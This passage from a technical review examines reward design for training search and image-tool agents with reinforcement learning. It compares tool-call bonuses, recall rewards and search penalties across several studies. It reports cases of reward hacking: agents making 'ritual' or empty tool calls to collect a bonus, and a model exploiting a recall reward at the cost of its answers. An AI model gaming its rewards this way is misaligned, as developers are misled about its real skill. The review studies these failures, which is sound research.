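How long a bonus should last depends on whether it teaches the agent to find information or only to write queries. A ritual call is a search that an agent makes because searches earned a reward, and that has no effect on its answer. The search for "perfume", followed by the right answer from memory, would be an example. An agent that did this on every question would have a perfect search rate and a perfect exact-match score, so neither measure can reveal ritual calls.

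### How to recognise a ritual call

The most direct test is to run the trained agent on the same questions with and without the search tool. If accuracy is the same, the searches weren't helping. Comparing rollouts that searched with those that didn't can't replace this test, because agents tend to call tools more often on hard tasks. The desktop agent in *Screenshots or Tools?* succeeded on 42% of the word-processing tasks where it called a tool and on 82% of those where it didn't. But giving it the tools for the whole set lowered accuracy only from 51.3% to 45.2%.

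Removing questions that a model can answer from memory can also change a comparison between text search agents. Shi and colleagues compared their 7-billion-parameter agent, DeepDiver, with the far larger DeepSeek-R1 on WebPuzzle, their set of 275 test questions about the open web. With search, the two scored almost the same, 37.6% and 37.1%. After the researchers removed the questions both models could answer without web access, DeepDiver led by 5.1 points. *SAAS* builds a similar check into training. If a question turns out not to need a search, a right answer loses a little reward for every search. If it does need one, the penalty applies only to searches beyond the necessary minimum.

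A tool's measured benefit also depends on how researchers disable it. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two image models that can crop and enlarge part of a picture. Their accuracies were 5.8 and 13.0 points lower when the tool was blocked but still described in the prompt than when the description was removed as well. Using the first method as the "no tool" condition would therefore overstate the tool's benefit.

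A difference in accuracy doesn't prove that the calls caused it, either. In the desktop study, accuracy on tasks with the VLC video player rose from 24.7% to 40.0% when tools became available, although the agent never called one. There were only 17 such tasks, and the researchers attributed the change to the different prompt and to chance.

Researchers can also check the searches themselves. If the retrieved text never contains the answer, the search probably didn't supply it. If the text does contain the answer, the search still may not have helped, because the model could have known it already. Repeated and empty queries, which Wang and colleagues counted, are a warning sign, but an agent could avoid both by changing one word in a useless query.

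The test that best matches the definition is to change the search results and see whether the agent's answer changes. Researchers could replace the passage about McComb with an unrelated one. A false passage would work less well, because an agent that ignores a false claim may be showing good judgement. None of the experiments below ran this test on a text search agent, so the evidence comes from the less direct measures.

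### Calls that run but accomplish nothing

The desktop study is the clearest case of more calls without more skill. At first, the agent almost never called its spreadsheet tools, such as one that sets a cell's value. The researchers then added a bonus for each call that ran without an error, did more than read data and didn't repeat an earlier call, whether or not the agent completed the task. They added the bonus after GRPO had rescaled the rewards, so the rescaling couldn't shrink it. Where the bonus applied, it was 0.1, which outweighed the signal of about 0.07 from the task's outcome.

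Spreadsheet-tool use rose from 0.03 to 0.33 within 23 training steps. It also rose from 0.02 to 0.29 when the software always picked the most probable token, so the new habit didn't depend on random sampling. But among 48 tasks held out from training, the agent didn't learn to consistently complete any that it had failed before. Accuracy didn't change on the seven that involved spreadsheet tools.

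This may be because a call can run without an error and still do nothing, as when a find-and-replace command looks for a pattern that isn't in the document. Between 98% and 100% of the calls ran without an error, but none of 23 pattern-based find-and-replace calls had the intended effect, and neither did any of 16 format conversions. The software reported success even when nothing had changed, so such a call could still earn the bonus.

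Training the model to imitate its better rollouts also raised tool use without raising accuracy. So did a separate test that added instructions for the tools to its prompt. The researchers conclude that the model needs data that teach it what the tools do, and that a better-designed reward won't fix the problem.

That conclusion is plausible for these tools, but the evidence for it is weak. The bonus experiment was a single run on 24 tasks, and 23 steps may be too few to learn a difficult command. Training on task success alone didn't improve held-out accuracy in any configuration tested either, so the failure wasn't specific to the bonus.

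### More help and more harm

An extra call can correct a wrong answer, spoil a right one or change nothing. Ma and colleagues separate these effects. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with the cropping tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. They then tested both throughout training, with and without the tool, on six sets of questions about details in images. The difference in accuracy splits into four terms:

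accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it = (call gain + schema gain) − (call harm + schema harm)

- Call gain is the share of questions that the model gets wrong without the tool but right after calling it.
- Call harm is the share that it gets right without the tool but wrong after calling it.
- Schema gain and schema harm are the same two changes on questions where the tool was available and the model didn't call it. ("Schema" refers to the tool's description in the prompt.)

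Each term is a product of three factors. For call gain:

P(wrong without the tool) × P(calls the tool | wrong without it) × P(right | calls, wrong without it)

The second factor measures how often the model calls, and the third measures how well its calls work. A bonus that teaches only a habit of calling raises the second factor but not the third. It also raises the second factor of call harm, so both terms grow.

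The table applies this to the models that Ma and colleagues trained on right answers alone, without a bonus. The last column, calculated from their figures, estimates the effect on accuracy if the model called the tool on every question. The estimate is rough because it assumes that calls on the remaining questions would work as well as those the model chose to make.

| | Wrong without the tool (%) | Wrong answers that a call corrects (%) | Right answers that a call spoils (%) | Effect of calling every time (points) |
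|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, before training | 51.6 | 9.7 | 39.8 | −14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, after training | 36.6 | 13.2 | 4.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-VL, before training | 47.0 | 41.1 | 15.7 | +11.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, after training | 30.7 | 36.6 | 6.8 | +6.5 |

For Qwen2.5-VL, a bonus that led to a call on every question would have lowered accuracy substantially at the start of training and raised it slightly at the end. Nearly all of that change came from fewer calls turning right answers into wrong ones. The share of wrong answers that calls corrected hardly changed, and the margins of error for its starting and final values overlap.

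Ma and colleagues also tested a conditional bonus of 0.1 for right answers that used the tool. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool more often, both on questions it could already answer and on those it couldn't. Call gain and call harm both rose, while the share of wrong answers that a call corrected rose only modestly. Qwen3-VL changed little, probably because it already knew the tool. These results appear as curves without exact figures, so the net benefit is hard to judge. Some of the extra calls did correct wrong answers, though, so they weren't all ritual.

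A model may correct its answer after a crop even if the crop didn't help. Ma and colleagues collected every call gain from the models trained without a bonus, and had people and Gemini 3 Pro judge whether the crop had helped. Both agreed that it had in 174 of 187 cases for Qwen3-VL, but in only 52 of 82 for Qwen2.5-VL, the less experienced model. Requiring both to agree is a strict standard, but over a third of Qwen2.5-VL's apparent gains remain in doubt.

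### A call on every question

Kim and colleagues, whose conditional bonus led to a tool call in every rollout, also measured how useful the extra calls were. They started from Mini-o3, an image agent that had already learned to crop, and trained it on 1,200 questions about the position of objects in 3D space. Their main test was 3DSRBench, which has 5,250 questions. They also used CV-Bench-3D, which has 1,200 questions on depth and distance, to check whether the improvement carried over to another test.

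| Training | Rollouts that use the tool at the end (%) | 3DSRBench (%) | CV-Bench-3D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Mini-o3) | – | 54.5 | 77.6 |
| Answer reward | 2 | 59.2 | 76.7 |
| Answer reward and tool bonus | 100 | 59.9 | 74.5 |
| Answer reward and entropy term | 3 | 62.9 | 78.8 |
| Answer reward, tool banned | 0 | 58.1 | – |
| Answer reward and entropy term, tool banned | 0 | 57.8 | – |

When tool use rose from 2% to 100%, accuracy rose by 0.7 points on the main test and fell by 2.2 on the other. The paper gives a single score for each version, and differences of about a point could come from variation between training runs. The safest reading is that the large increase in tool use made little difference to accuracy. In a second experiment, with medical images and a wider range of tools, a bonus again led the agent to use tools almost always, and accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.2%.

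The extra crops mostly covered the same image regions as other crops. At step 40, Kim and colleagues sampled 50 rollouts for each training question. The agent with the bonus made about three times as many crops as the one without it. On a scale where 1 means identical crops, the average overlap between crops for the same question was 0.557 with the bonus and 0.554 without. The equivalent for a text agent would be repeatedly sending near-copies of one query. The reasoning before each crop also grew more repetitive during training, with or without the bonus.

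The entropy term, which gave the best result, rewards variety directly. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, and the term pushes entropy up whenever it falls below a target. With this term, the overlap between crops fell to 0.494.

Kim and colleagues also tried the fading bonus from *Pixel Reasoner*, and tool use reached nearly 100% within 20 steps. This is surprising because the bonus stops once tool use reaches 30%. They don't explain why use kept climbing, but the result suggests that a bonus designed to fade may not keep tool use moderate.

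### Paying for what a call finds

If rewarding calls mainly produces more calls, an alternative is to reward what they find. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards of both kinds on an image agent in *HaPRL*. They recorded how a person searched each of 1,104 high-resolution pictures for the answer to a question. During training, a separate model compared the agent's crops with that record and rated the search. The rating multiplied the reward for a right answer, so a wrong answer received no reward however good the search was.

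The researchers then replaced the human record with measures that were easier to obtain, including a hand-designed bonus for every crop that wasn't a near-copy of an earlier one. All versions used Qwen3-VL-4B, the same questions and the same supervised cold start. Accuracy is an average over six test sets.

| Reward for right answers depends on | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 34.0 |
| Crops that aren't near-copies (tool bonus) | 35.7 |
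| A model's rating of the search, with no reference | 36.4 |
| How much of the region with the evidence the crops cover | 38.6 |
| A rating against a search path written by a stronger model | 39.9 |
| A rating against the human record | 44.3 |

The tool bonus added 1.7 points, and rewarding crops that covered the right region added 4.6. The second reward is the closest image equivalent of a recall reward in text search. Someone has to mark the right region for each question, which takes about ten seconds, or roughly three hours for the whole set, while the full human records took 27.6 hours.

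The untrained model, looking at each picture once without cropping, scored 40.1%, and only the version with the human record beat that. The supervised cold start had cut accuracy to 31.4%, and the bonus recovered less than half of that loss. With a gentler cold start, the answer reward alone reached 43.2% and the version with the human record reached 49.0%, but Chen and colleagues didn't try the bonus there. The bonus's small gain may therefore be due as much to the poor starting point as to the bonus itself.

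They also argue that rewarding only answers makes searches worse. On their hardest test set, training this way raised accuracy from 6.6% to 8.5%, while the average rating of the searches behind right answers fell from 71.5 to 65.6. But those accuracies correspond to 7 and 9 right answers out of 106, far too few to support the claim. Across all six test sets, the average rating barely changed, from 82.0 to 82.1, which better supports the more modest finding that an answer reward leaves search quality unchanged.

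The rewards may rank differently in text search, where Jin and colleagues tested the narrower recall reward and found no consistent gain.

### Searches made for the wrong reason

An agent can learn to make empty searches without any bonus. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use a web search tool and a Python tool. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual questions from NQ, and half were maths problems. The reward depended only on the answer.

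In each run, the researchers added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions and to none of the maths problems. They then gave the trained agent the same maths problems with and without the cue, so any difference in searching came from the cue. The table shows how often the agent searched. DeepMath and GSM8K are sets of maths problems.

| Cue | DeepMath, with cue (%) | DeepMath, without (%) | GSM8K, with cue (%) | GSM8K, without (%) |
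|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Label resembling a web index entry | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
| The label "REFERENCE" | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |

The web-index label raised needless searching on GSM8K by 39.2 points. An agent trained without cues searched on at most 3.9% of the problems when tested with the same cues. The effect also depended on how reliably the cue had signalled a factual question. With the answer-tag instruction, the effect was still substantial when at least 80% of the cued training questions were factual, but nearly vanished at 70% or below.

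The agent had to be good at using a tool before a cue could trigger the tool's use. During the 30 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed flat. Cues that suggested programming, such as the header of a code notebook, produced little needless use of Python. Moving these cues to the factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points, so a cue's meaning also mattered. Each version had only one run, but the pattern held across several cues.

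These searches aren't strictly ritual calls, because searching itself was never rewarded. But since they occurred without a bonus, empty searches in an agent trained with a bonus aren't enough to show that the bonus caused them. Showing that requires a comparison with an agent trained the same way but without the bonus.

A bonus could plausibly make this kind of shortcut worse. R1-Searcher's first stage, for example, gives the model no reason to check whether a question needs a search. Testing the model on arithmetic problems with R1-Searcher's training prompt would show whether the later answer reward corrected this.

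Yang and colleagues removed the effect by subtracting 0.5 for each call that another model, GPT-5 Nano, judged unnecessary. Searching on maths problems fell to 0.3% or less, and accuracy on those problems held up. They report this penalty's results only on maths, so it may also have discouraged useful searches on factual questions, since the judge approves a call only if a competent model couldn't answer without the tool.

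### R1-Searcher on harder questions

R1-Searcher's own experiments don't isolate the effect of the search bonus, but Shi and colleagues ran an outside test of the finished agent. They compared it in English with DeepDiver and DeepResearcher, another search agent trained on Wikipedia-based questions, and counted the queries each agent sent per question.

| | WebPuzzle accuracy (%) | WebPuzzle queries | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA queries |
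|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher | 13.7 | 1.9 | 57.9 | 2.3 |
| DeepResearcher | 15.0 | 7.5 | 56.6 | 4.4 |
| DeepDiver | 26.1 | 14.7 | 58.4 | 10.4 |

R1-Searcher, which was trained partly on HotpotQA questions, matched DeepDiver on that benchmark with less than a quarter of the queries. It sent about two per question, which is what a two-hop question should need, so these don't look like ritual calls. On WebPuzzle, which is much harder, R1-Searcher sent slightly fewer queries. It seems to have learned a fixed routine that suits two-hop questions, and it doesn't search more when that routine fails.

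The first-stage bonus, which rewards only the first search, could have contributed to the routine. But the training questions explain it at least as well, since most need about two searches. The query counts alone don't explain the accuracy gap. DeepResearcher sent four times as many queries as R1-Searcher on WebPuzzle and scored only 1.3 points higher.

The agents differ in many other ways. DeepDiver trained on WebPuzzle's training questions and the live web, while R1-Searcher trained on a fixed copy of Wikipedia. DeepDiver also began with a supervised cold start on transcripts from DeepSeek-R1, and it had its own conditional search bonus, though that bonus should have had almost no effect. The English WebPuzzle is a machine translation from Chinese, which could have hurt any of the agents. DeepDiver was further handicapped because it had learned to search in Chinese.

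Shi and colleagues also had GPT-4o count how often each agent checked facts or filtered out irrelevant results. On WebPuzzle, it counted 1.72 instances per rollout for DeepDiver and 0.17 for R1-Searcher. Most of that gap exists because DeepDiver searched more, since the figures per query are 0.12 and 0.09. On HotpotQA, the difference per query is larger, at 0.15 versus 0.04.

The evidence doesn't include R1-Searcher's accuracy with its search tool switched off. Shi and colleagues argue that models can answer many Wikipedia-based questions from memory. If R1-Searcher could answer most of its HotpotQA questions from memory, its two queries might be only a ritual.

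### Can empty calls pay off later?

Search bonuses could be useful even if they don't teach good searching. A temporary bonus can get the agent to search during rollouts, and the outcome reward can then favour the searches that work. The experiments on bonuses for desktop and image tools don't refute this argument, because they kept the bonus in place until training ended.

Kim and colleagues found some evidence that a tool can help an agent learn even if the agent later largely stops using it. Their agent trained on the answer reward ended up using its tool in only 2% of rollouts, yet it scored 1.1 points higher than an agent that never had the tool. With the entropy term, the gap was 5.1 points, although tool use again ended near zero. They compare the tool to scaffolding that can be removed after the early stages of learning. Applying the entropy term for only the first 60 steps preserved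 most of its benefit, with a score of 62.5%.

This is stronger evidence for giving an agent early access to a tool and varied practice with it than for rewarding calls. The agent with the bonus had far more practice than any other and gained little. The 62.9% is also the best score from any point in training, measured on the same questions used as the test.

Ma and colleagues found no such benefit. They trained models with and without access to the cropping tool, then tested both without it. Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.6% after training with the tool and 64.4% after training without it, while Qwen3-VL scored 68.1% and 67.8%, respectively. Ma and colleagues asked mostly about small details, whereas Kim and colleagues asked about spatial relations, so both results may be right. But early practice with a tool doesn't always help a model once the tool is removed.

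The best evidence that an early stage can help a later one comes from Chen and colleagues. They trained one agent on 400 questions with the answer reward and another with the reward based on human searches. Both then trained on the answer reward alone for 600 more questions. Averaged over three runs, this second stage added 0.9 points to the first agent and 5.8 to the second. What a model learns first can change how much it later improves with the same answer reward. However, the successful first stage rewarded careful searching, which is nearly the opposite of rewarding any call. The researchers didn't try their hand-designed bonus as a first stage.

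The defence works only if some early calls succeed. If none does, as with the desktop agent's find-and-replace commands, more calls produce no successes for the outcome reward to reinforce.

### Why text search is an easier case

A text agent's first searches are much more likely to succeed than a model's first uses of cropping or desktop tools. When Shi and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search, without training it to do so, its accuracy rose from 7.4% to 17.0% on WebPuzzle, from 28.4% to 65.3% on short factual questions, and from 19.7% to 40.8% on a Chinese version of Bamboogle. Access to the cropping tool lowered the untrained Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 6.4 points, and access to desktop tools lowered a non-reasoning model's accuracy by 5.9 points.

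Search queries are easier to write than the other calls. A model can copy words from the question, and a search engine will often find something relevant even if the wording is poor. A crop needs the right coordinates, and a find-and-replace command needs a pattern that matches exactly. Search results are also readable, so a model has some chance of noticing that they are off topic. The desktop software, by contrast, reported that a useless call had succeeded.

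The desktop result, in which the skill never appeared, is therefore the least likely to carry over to text search. Harm from tool calls may also be a smaller problem there. Adding web search did lower DeepSeek-R1's score on WebPuzzle's riddles from 32.9% to 31.0%, but that is a difference of about three questions out of 145.

The image studies found that a bonus raises the number of calls more than their quality. That finding is more likely to carry over to search, because a search bonus doesn't depend on what the query returns. Developers also can't assume that the outcome reward will improve the queries afterwards, since it didn't for Zhao and colleagues' text agent.

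The advantage of text search is also greatest for the first query. In the perfume question, the question contains the words needed to identify the singer, but the query about the singer's birthplace depends on reading the first result correctly. A bonus like R1-Searcher's could therefore lead to useful first searches, but the model would still have to learn the second step from the answer reward.

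## When is the bonus removed, and what happens afterwards?

The answer reward can teach that second step only if the search bonus doesn't outweigh it, so developers have to decide how long to give the bonus. Song and colleagues stop R1-Searcher's bonus after 350 questions. Other developers change rewards when a measured score peaks or levels off. In *Pixel Reasoner*, an image and video agent, the bonus fades out as tool use rises.

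Some bonuses are never removed, such as the one for the Leader in *MultiAgent-OPD*. In *LexiHorizon* (2026), which trains an agent for long searches, a fully correct answer earns 0.9 plus 0.0045 for each tool call, up to 30 calls. The cap limits the bonus to 0.135 per rollout, but the formula does not shrink it as training goes on.

Under GRPO, shrinking the bonus doesn't fully phase it out gradually. The size of a flat bonus cancels out when a question's rollouts are all right or all wrong. If a developer lowered the bonus from 0.5 to 0.01 over several hundred steps, its effect on those questions would stay the same until the bonus reached exactly zero. Giving the bonus on a shrinking share of questions would avoid this. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar schedule for control messages that the agent has to follow. Many early rollouts include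 them, fewer do in mid-training, and none do at the end. None of the search bonuses covered here fades this way.

### DeSA: reward retrieval first, then answers

In text search, the closest experiment to removing a search bonus at a set time is DeSA (Decoupling Search-and-Answering), the training method that Wang and colleagues proposed after counting faulty searches. DeSA removes a recall reward rather than a search bonus. Stage 1 rewards only recall, and Stage 2 rewards only an exact match (EM) on the final answer.

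On the perfume question, DeSA's Stage 1 gives no reward for a search that finds nothing useful, while R1-Searcher's first stage would reward it. But DeSA's Stage 1 gives the full reward to a rollout that retrieves "McComb, Mississippi" and then answers "Houston", because the answer doesn't count yet.

The table follows the 3-billion-parameter model and compares it with an agent trained on EM alone.

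| | EM reward only | DeSA after Stage 1 | DeSA after Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with a search fault (%) | 23.36 | 14.60 | 6.96 |
| Retrieved text contains the answer (%) | 59.5 | 62.55 | 64.5 |
| EM (%) | 36.0 | 29.2 | 40.3 |

After the recall reward ended, the share of faulty rollouts halved and retrieval improved slightly, even though Stage 2 rewarded only the answer. Training with the same EM reward from the beginning produced more than three times as many faulty rollouts. This is the best evidence from text search that an early reward can have a lasting effect. It also fits the two-choice model, if searching had already overtaken memory by the switch.

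The gain in accuracy is less certain. Averaged over seven question sets, EM was 0.363 for DeSA and 0.336 for the EM-only agent. These averages weight every set equally, which probably explains why they are lower than the figures in the table. About 60% of the gain came from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. On the other six sets the average gain was 1.3 points, and on NQ the DeSA agent did worse. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 0.396 to 0.418, and Bamboogle did not contribute to that gain.

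### Switching too late, and switching too early

During Stage 1, EM rose until about step 50 and then dropped abruptly, while recall kept rising. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had started to exploit the recall reward at the expense of its answers. This is likely given how the reward works. Another search can raise recall but never lower it, and there is no penalty for failing to answer, so the model could use all four of its turns on searches. They don't report how many rollouts ended without an answer, which would test this explanation.

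Wang and colleagues recommend switching to Stage 2 at the last checkpoint before EM falls. To test this, they switched at steps 50, 100 and 200. The runs that switched after the fall needed much more training before they answered well again, and they were less stable. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the loss in final accuracy is unclear.

The test covers only late switches, because the earliest was at step 50. For a search bonus, switching too early may be the greater danger, as in the illustration with Agent A. R1-Searcher's first stage is far shorter than DeSA's, with 5,600 rollouts compared with about 128,000 in DeSA's first 50 steps if each batch contains 512 questions. A model may need less practice to learn to make a search call than to learn to find an answer, but neither paper tests a shorter first stage.

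Shi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between switching and not switching when they trained DeepDiver, though they changed how strictly they graded answers rather than a search bonus. The reward stopped rising after about 80 steps of loose grading, and they continued training from that point separately with loose and strict grading. Strict grading raised accuracy on WebPuzzle from 29.1% to 37.6%, while loose grading brought almost no improvement there and a seven-point drop on another test set. A search bonus could be tested the same way, by continuing training from one checkpoint with and without the bonus.

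### Are separate stages necessary?

Wang and colleagues also trained the smaller model in a single stage, with half the reward for recall and half for EM. It averaged 0.350, between the EM-only agent's 0.336 and DeSA's 0.363. They suggest that the two rewards conflict when mixed. But they tried only one mixture, and its gap from DeSA is again largest on Bamboogle, where it is five questions.

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that adding retrieval rewards to the answer reward improved overall performance under matched training conditions. The effect on training depended on which retrieval signal they used and which steps received the credit. The improvement is compatible with DeSA's results, since Wang and colleagues also found that mixing the two rewards beat using the answer reward alone. Rewarding retrieval seems to help whether it is mixed with the answer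 reward or done in a separate stage, but the evidence that it should have a separate stage is weaker.

Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments comes closer to a temporary search bonus. In Stage 1, they subtracted 0.2 from any rollout with a search fault. Not searching at all counted as a fault, so the penalty probably acted partly as a search bonus. At the end of Stage 1, only 5.09% of rollouts had a fault, compared with 14.60% without the penalty. But the cleaner searching didn't lead to better answers. Recall during training fell below that of the run without the penalty after about 40 steps, and after Stage 2 the agent averaged 0.347, compared with 0.363 without the penalty.

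### Tool use after the tool rewards end

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* describes ToolsRL, a two-stage method for training a 7-billion-parameter model that can zoom in on, rotate, flip and draw on images. Stage 1 lasts 200 steps and rewards accurate tool use, such as a crop that covers the right object or a rotation that turns a document upright. Stage 2 drops the tool reward and runs for another 200 steps, rewarding only the answer and its format.

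The model still made about 3 to 5 tool calls per question throughout Stage 2, so the habit continued for at least 200 steps after the reward for tool calls ended. A model trained on the answer reward from the start made about one call per question, and adding a conditional bonus raised that only modestly.

The researchers also varied which calls earned a reward in Stage 1. One reward scores the best call in the rollout. Extra calls can raise this reward but not lower it, and a model trained on it alone made many redundant calls. The other reward scores only the call that produced the image the model names in its answer, and a model trained on it alone made few calls and explored little. ToolsRL averages the two rewards, and its call count fell in between.

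The table's last column is the unweighted average of all 11 test scores. "Altered documents" are pages that the researchers rotated or flipped, and VisualProbe tests the ability to find small details.

| Training | Altered documents | VisualProbe | Average of 11 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 62.6 | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Answer reward and conditional bonus | 71.1 | 44.1 | 63.4 |
| Answer and tool rewards in one stage | 58.1 | 41.4 | 62.3 |
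| Two stages, best call only | 60.3 | 43.4 | 64.0 |
| Two stages, named call only | 65.4 | 39.7 | 64.1 |
| Two stages, both (ToolsRL) | 77.3 | 46.5 | 67.8 |

When Stage 1 used only one of the two tool rewards, training in two stages gave no higher an average than the answer reward alone. The choice of rewards in Stage 1 therefore matters at least as much as when the stage ends. Two of the 11 scores account for two thirds of ToolsRL's advantage over the answer reward. The comparison runs also seem to have skipped Stage 1 without replacing it, in which case ToolsRL had twice as much training.

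A side experiment shows how a bad first stage can leave the model with a bad habit. When Stage 1 included documents that were already upright, the model learned to name the original image as the correct one. After training, it made 6.98 calls per question on the altered documents and scored 67.1. When Stage 1 used only altered documents, the model learned more about using its tools, and it scored 79.4 with 4.26 calls per question.

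### Too many searches

Text agents can also search too much after the answer reward takes over. In *SAAS*, an agent trained with only the answer reward and no search bonus almost never skipped searching by step 50. By the end, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence. The answer reward alone is therefore enough to cause the problem. A bonus could make it harder to fix, though, since an agent that always searches tends to keep doing so.

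Song and colleagues addressed this in *R1-Searcher++*, which replaces the search bonus with a supervised cold start and adds a "group reward" for searching less. Among the rollouts of one question, only those that are right and used the fewest searches of any right rollout receive it:

extra reward = min(2σ², 2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the number of searches. Suppose all 16 rollouts answer correctly, half after one search and half after three. Then σ is 1, and the one-search rollouts receive a reward of 1 for the answer and an extra 2, while the three-search rollouts receive only 1. Once all the rollouts use the same number of searches, σ is zero and the extra reward disappears.

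This can reward a lucky guess more than searching. If one rollout guesses correctly without searching and the other 15 each answer correctly after two searches, the guess receives about 1.47 and the others receive 1.

The table compares the finished agent with R1-Searcher. Both use Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct here, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

| | R1-Searcher, searches | R1-Searcher++, searches | R1-Searcher, judged correct (%) | R1-Searcher++, judged correct (%) |
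|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.18 | 1.44 | 62.2 | 64.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 2.23 | 1.18 | 63.4 | 64.4 |
| Bamboogle | 2.17 | 1.74 | 54.4 | 59.2 |
| MuSiQue | 2.61 | 2.06 | 31.4 | 32.8 |
| Average | 2.30 | 1.61 | 52.9 | 55.2 |

R1-Searcher++ used 30% fewer searches than R1-Searcher, and the judge marked slightly more of its answers correct. F1 fell from 45.6 to 45.3 in the paper's averages. Those averages don't match the scores for the four sets, which average 54.5 and 53.7, but both pairs show a drop. Overall, accuracy probably stayed about the same, so many of R1-Searcher's searches were unnecessary for an agent trained like R1-Searcher++.

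Even without the group reward, the new agent searched less than R1-Searcher, making 1.91 searches per question on Bamboogle and 2.37 on MuSiQue. By that measure, the group reward accounts for 40% of the reduction on Bamboogle and 56% on MuSiQue. The rest could come from the supervised stage, from a prompt instructing the model to prefer its own knowledge, or from extra training that helps it memorise what it retrieves.

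### Charging for searches after the agent has learned to search

*SAAS* starts training with only an answer reward, measured by F1. When performance on validation questions stops improving, training moves to Stage II, which also penalizes unnecessary searches. This is almost the reverse of a temporary bonus, but both approaches require choosing when to change the reward.

In Stage II, the software runs four rollouts of each question with search disabled and four with it enabled. What a search costs depends on the results:

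- If at least two rollouts are right with search disabled, every search costs 0.05.
- If none is right with search disabled but at least one is right with it enabled, only searches beyond the fewest that led to a right answer cost 0.05 each.
- In all other cases, searches are free.

*SAAS* applies the search penalty only to rollouts whose answers are fully right, with an F1 of 1. This protects an agent that still searches badly from being trained to stop searching. Suppose all four search-enabled rollouts are wrong and only one of them searched, once. If every search were penalized by 0.05, that rollout would get −0.05 and the others 0. GRPO would turn this difference into advantages of −1.73 and +0.58, so training would strongly discourage searching just because nothing had worked yet. Under the *SAAS* rule, all four rollouts get 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

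When the researchers did apply a fixed penalty to searches, the number of searches dropped sharply and training collapsed around step 250.

Making the penalty for searching depend on the answer isn't enough; the penalty also has to be delayed. When the researchers penalized searches from the start, a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%, while its searches fell only from 1.13 to 0.95 per question. Early in training, searching may have only a small advantage over memory, and a penalty can erase it. The model could also learn not to search on easy questions and carry that habit over to harder ones, since the same weights handle both.

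The penalty also has to change as the model improves. The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. When the researchers fixed each question's category before training, accuracy was 42.8%.

After Stage II began, the average number of searches fell from about 2.0 to below 1.0, and F1 dipped slightly before levelling off. The table compares the finished agents with agents trained with GRPO on the answer reward alone.

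| | GRPO, accuracy (%) | *SAAS*, accuracy (%) | GRPO, searches | *SAAS*, searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 46.5 | 45.8 | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.2 | 48.7 | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.6 | 52.8 | 2.21 | 1.25 |

Cutting searches by 43% to 67% lowered accuracy by about a point on average. The drop was larger on some multi-hop questions. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 4.0 points on HotpotQA, where it averaged less than one search per question, though these questions usually need two facts. The paper says the method maintains accuracy, which is roughly true of the averages but not of this model on HotpotQA.

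### How to tell when to stop the bonus

The simplest sign of when to remove the bonus is the share of rollouts that search, but both high and low shares can mislead. When Agent A lost its bonus at step 49, more than half of its rollouts were searching, yet its answers were still less accurate when it searched than when it relied on memory. When Kim and colleagues trained their image agent on answers alone, its tool use almost vanished while its accuracy rose. The fading bonus in *Pixel Reasoner* depends on this share. It worked for Su and colleagues, but with the same bonus, Kim and colleagues' agent ended up calling its tool almost every time.

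The share of valid calls can reveal problems that don't show up in the share of rollouts that call the tool. Su and colleagues fine-tuned one version of their model without examples of recovering from mistakes. During reinforcement learning with the bonus, this version used its tools more at first, but a growing share of its calls failed. Some rollouts contained an error message and still ended with the right answer, so they earned both the bonus and the answer reward without any help from the tool. Over four test sets, this version averaged 72.9, compared with 75.0 for the normally fine-tuned model trained without the bonus and 77.5 for the full method. A low rate of valid calls is therefore a good reason to delay the switch or fix the format, though DeSA's fault penalty showed that a high rate isn't enough to justify switching.

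Scores for the agent's answers are the best-tested kind of sign. Wang and colleagues watched for a fall in EM, and Shi and colleagues changed their grading after the training reward levelled off. *SAAS* waited for a plateau on validation questions, which are kept out of training. But scores can plateau whether the agent has learned to search or has given up searching and answers well from memory.

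Based on the two-choice model, a more direct sign that the bonus can be removed would be the agent's accuracy with search minus its accuracy without it. Once this gap is clearly positive, the answer reward should keep the agent searching without a bonus. Su and colleagues tracked a similar gap, between tool rollouts and text-only rollouts, and saw it narrow as the model practised. *SAAS* makes a fairer comparison by running the same questions with search enabled and disabled, but it uses the results to set penalties, not to decide when to remove a bonus.

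| Sign | Has anyone used it to change a reward? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rollouts that use the tool | Yes, in *Pixel Reasoner* (images and video) | Worked there, but tool use rose to nearly 100% in a later test |
| Share of valid calls | No | Useful as a warning; cleaner searches didn't improve final accuracy in DeSA |
| Accuracy starts to fall | Yes, in DeSA (text, recall reward) | Later switches slowed recovery and made training less stable |
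| Training reward or validation score stops rising | Yes, in DeepDiver (text, grading) and *SAAS* (text, search charges) | Switching beat not switching in DeepDiver; delaying the charge beat charging from the start in *SAAS* |
| Accuracy with search minus accuracy without it | No | Untested |

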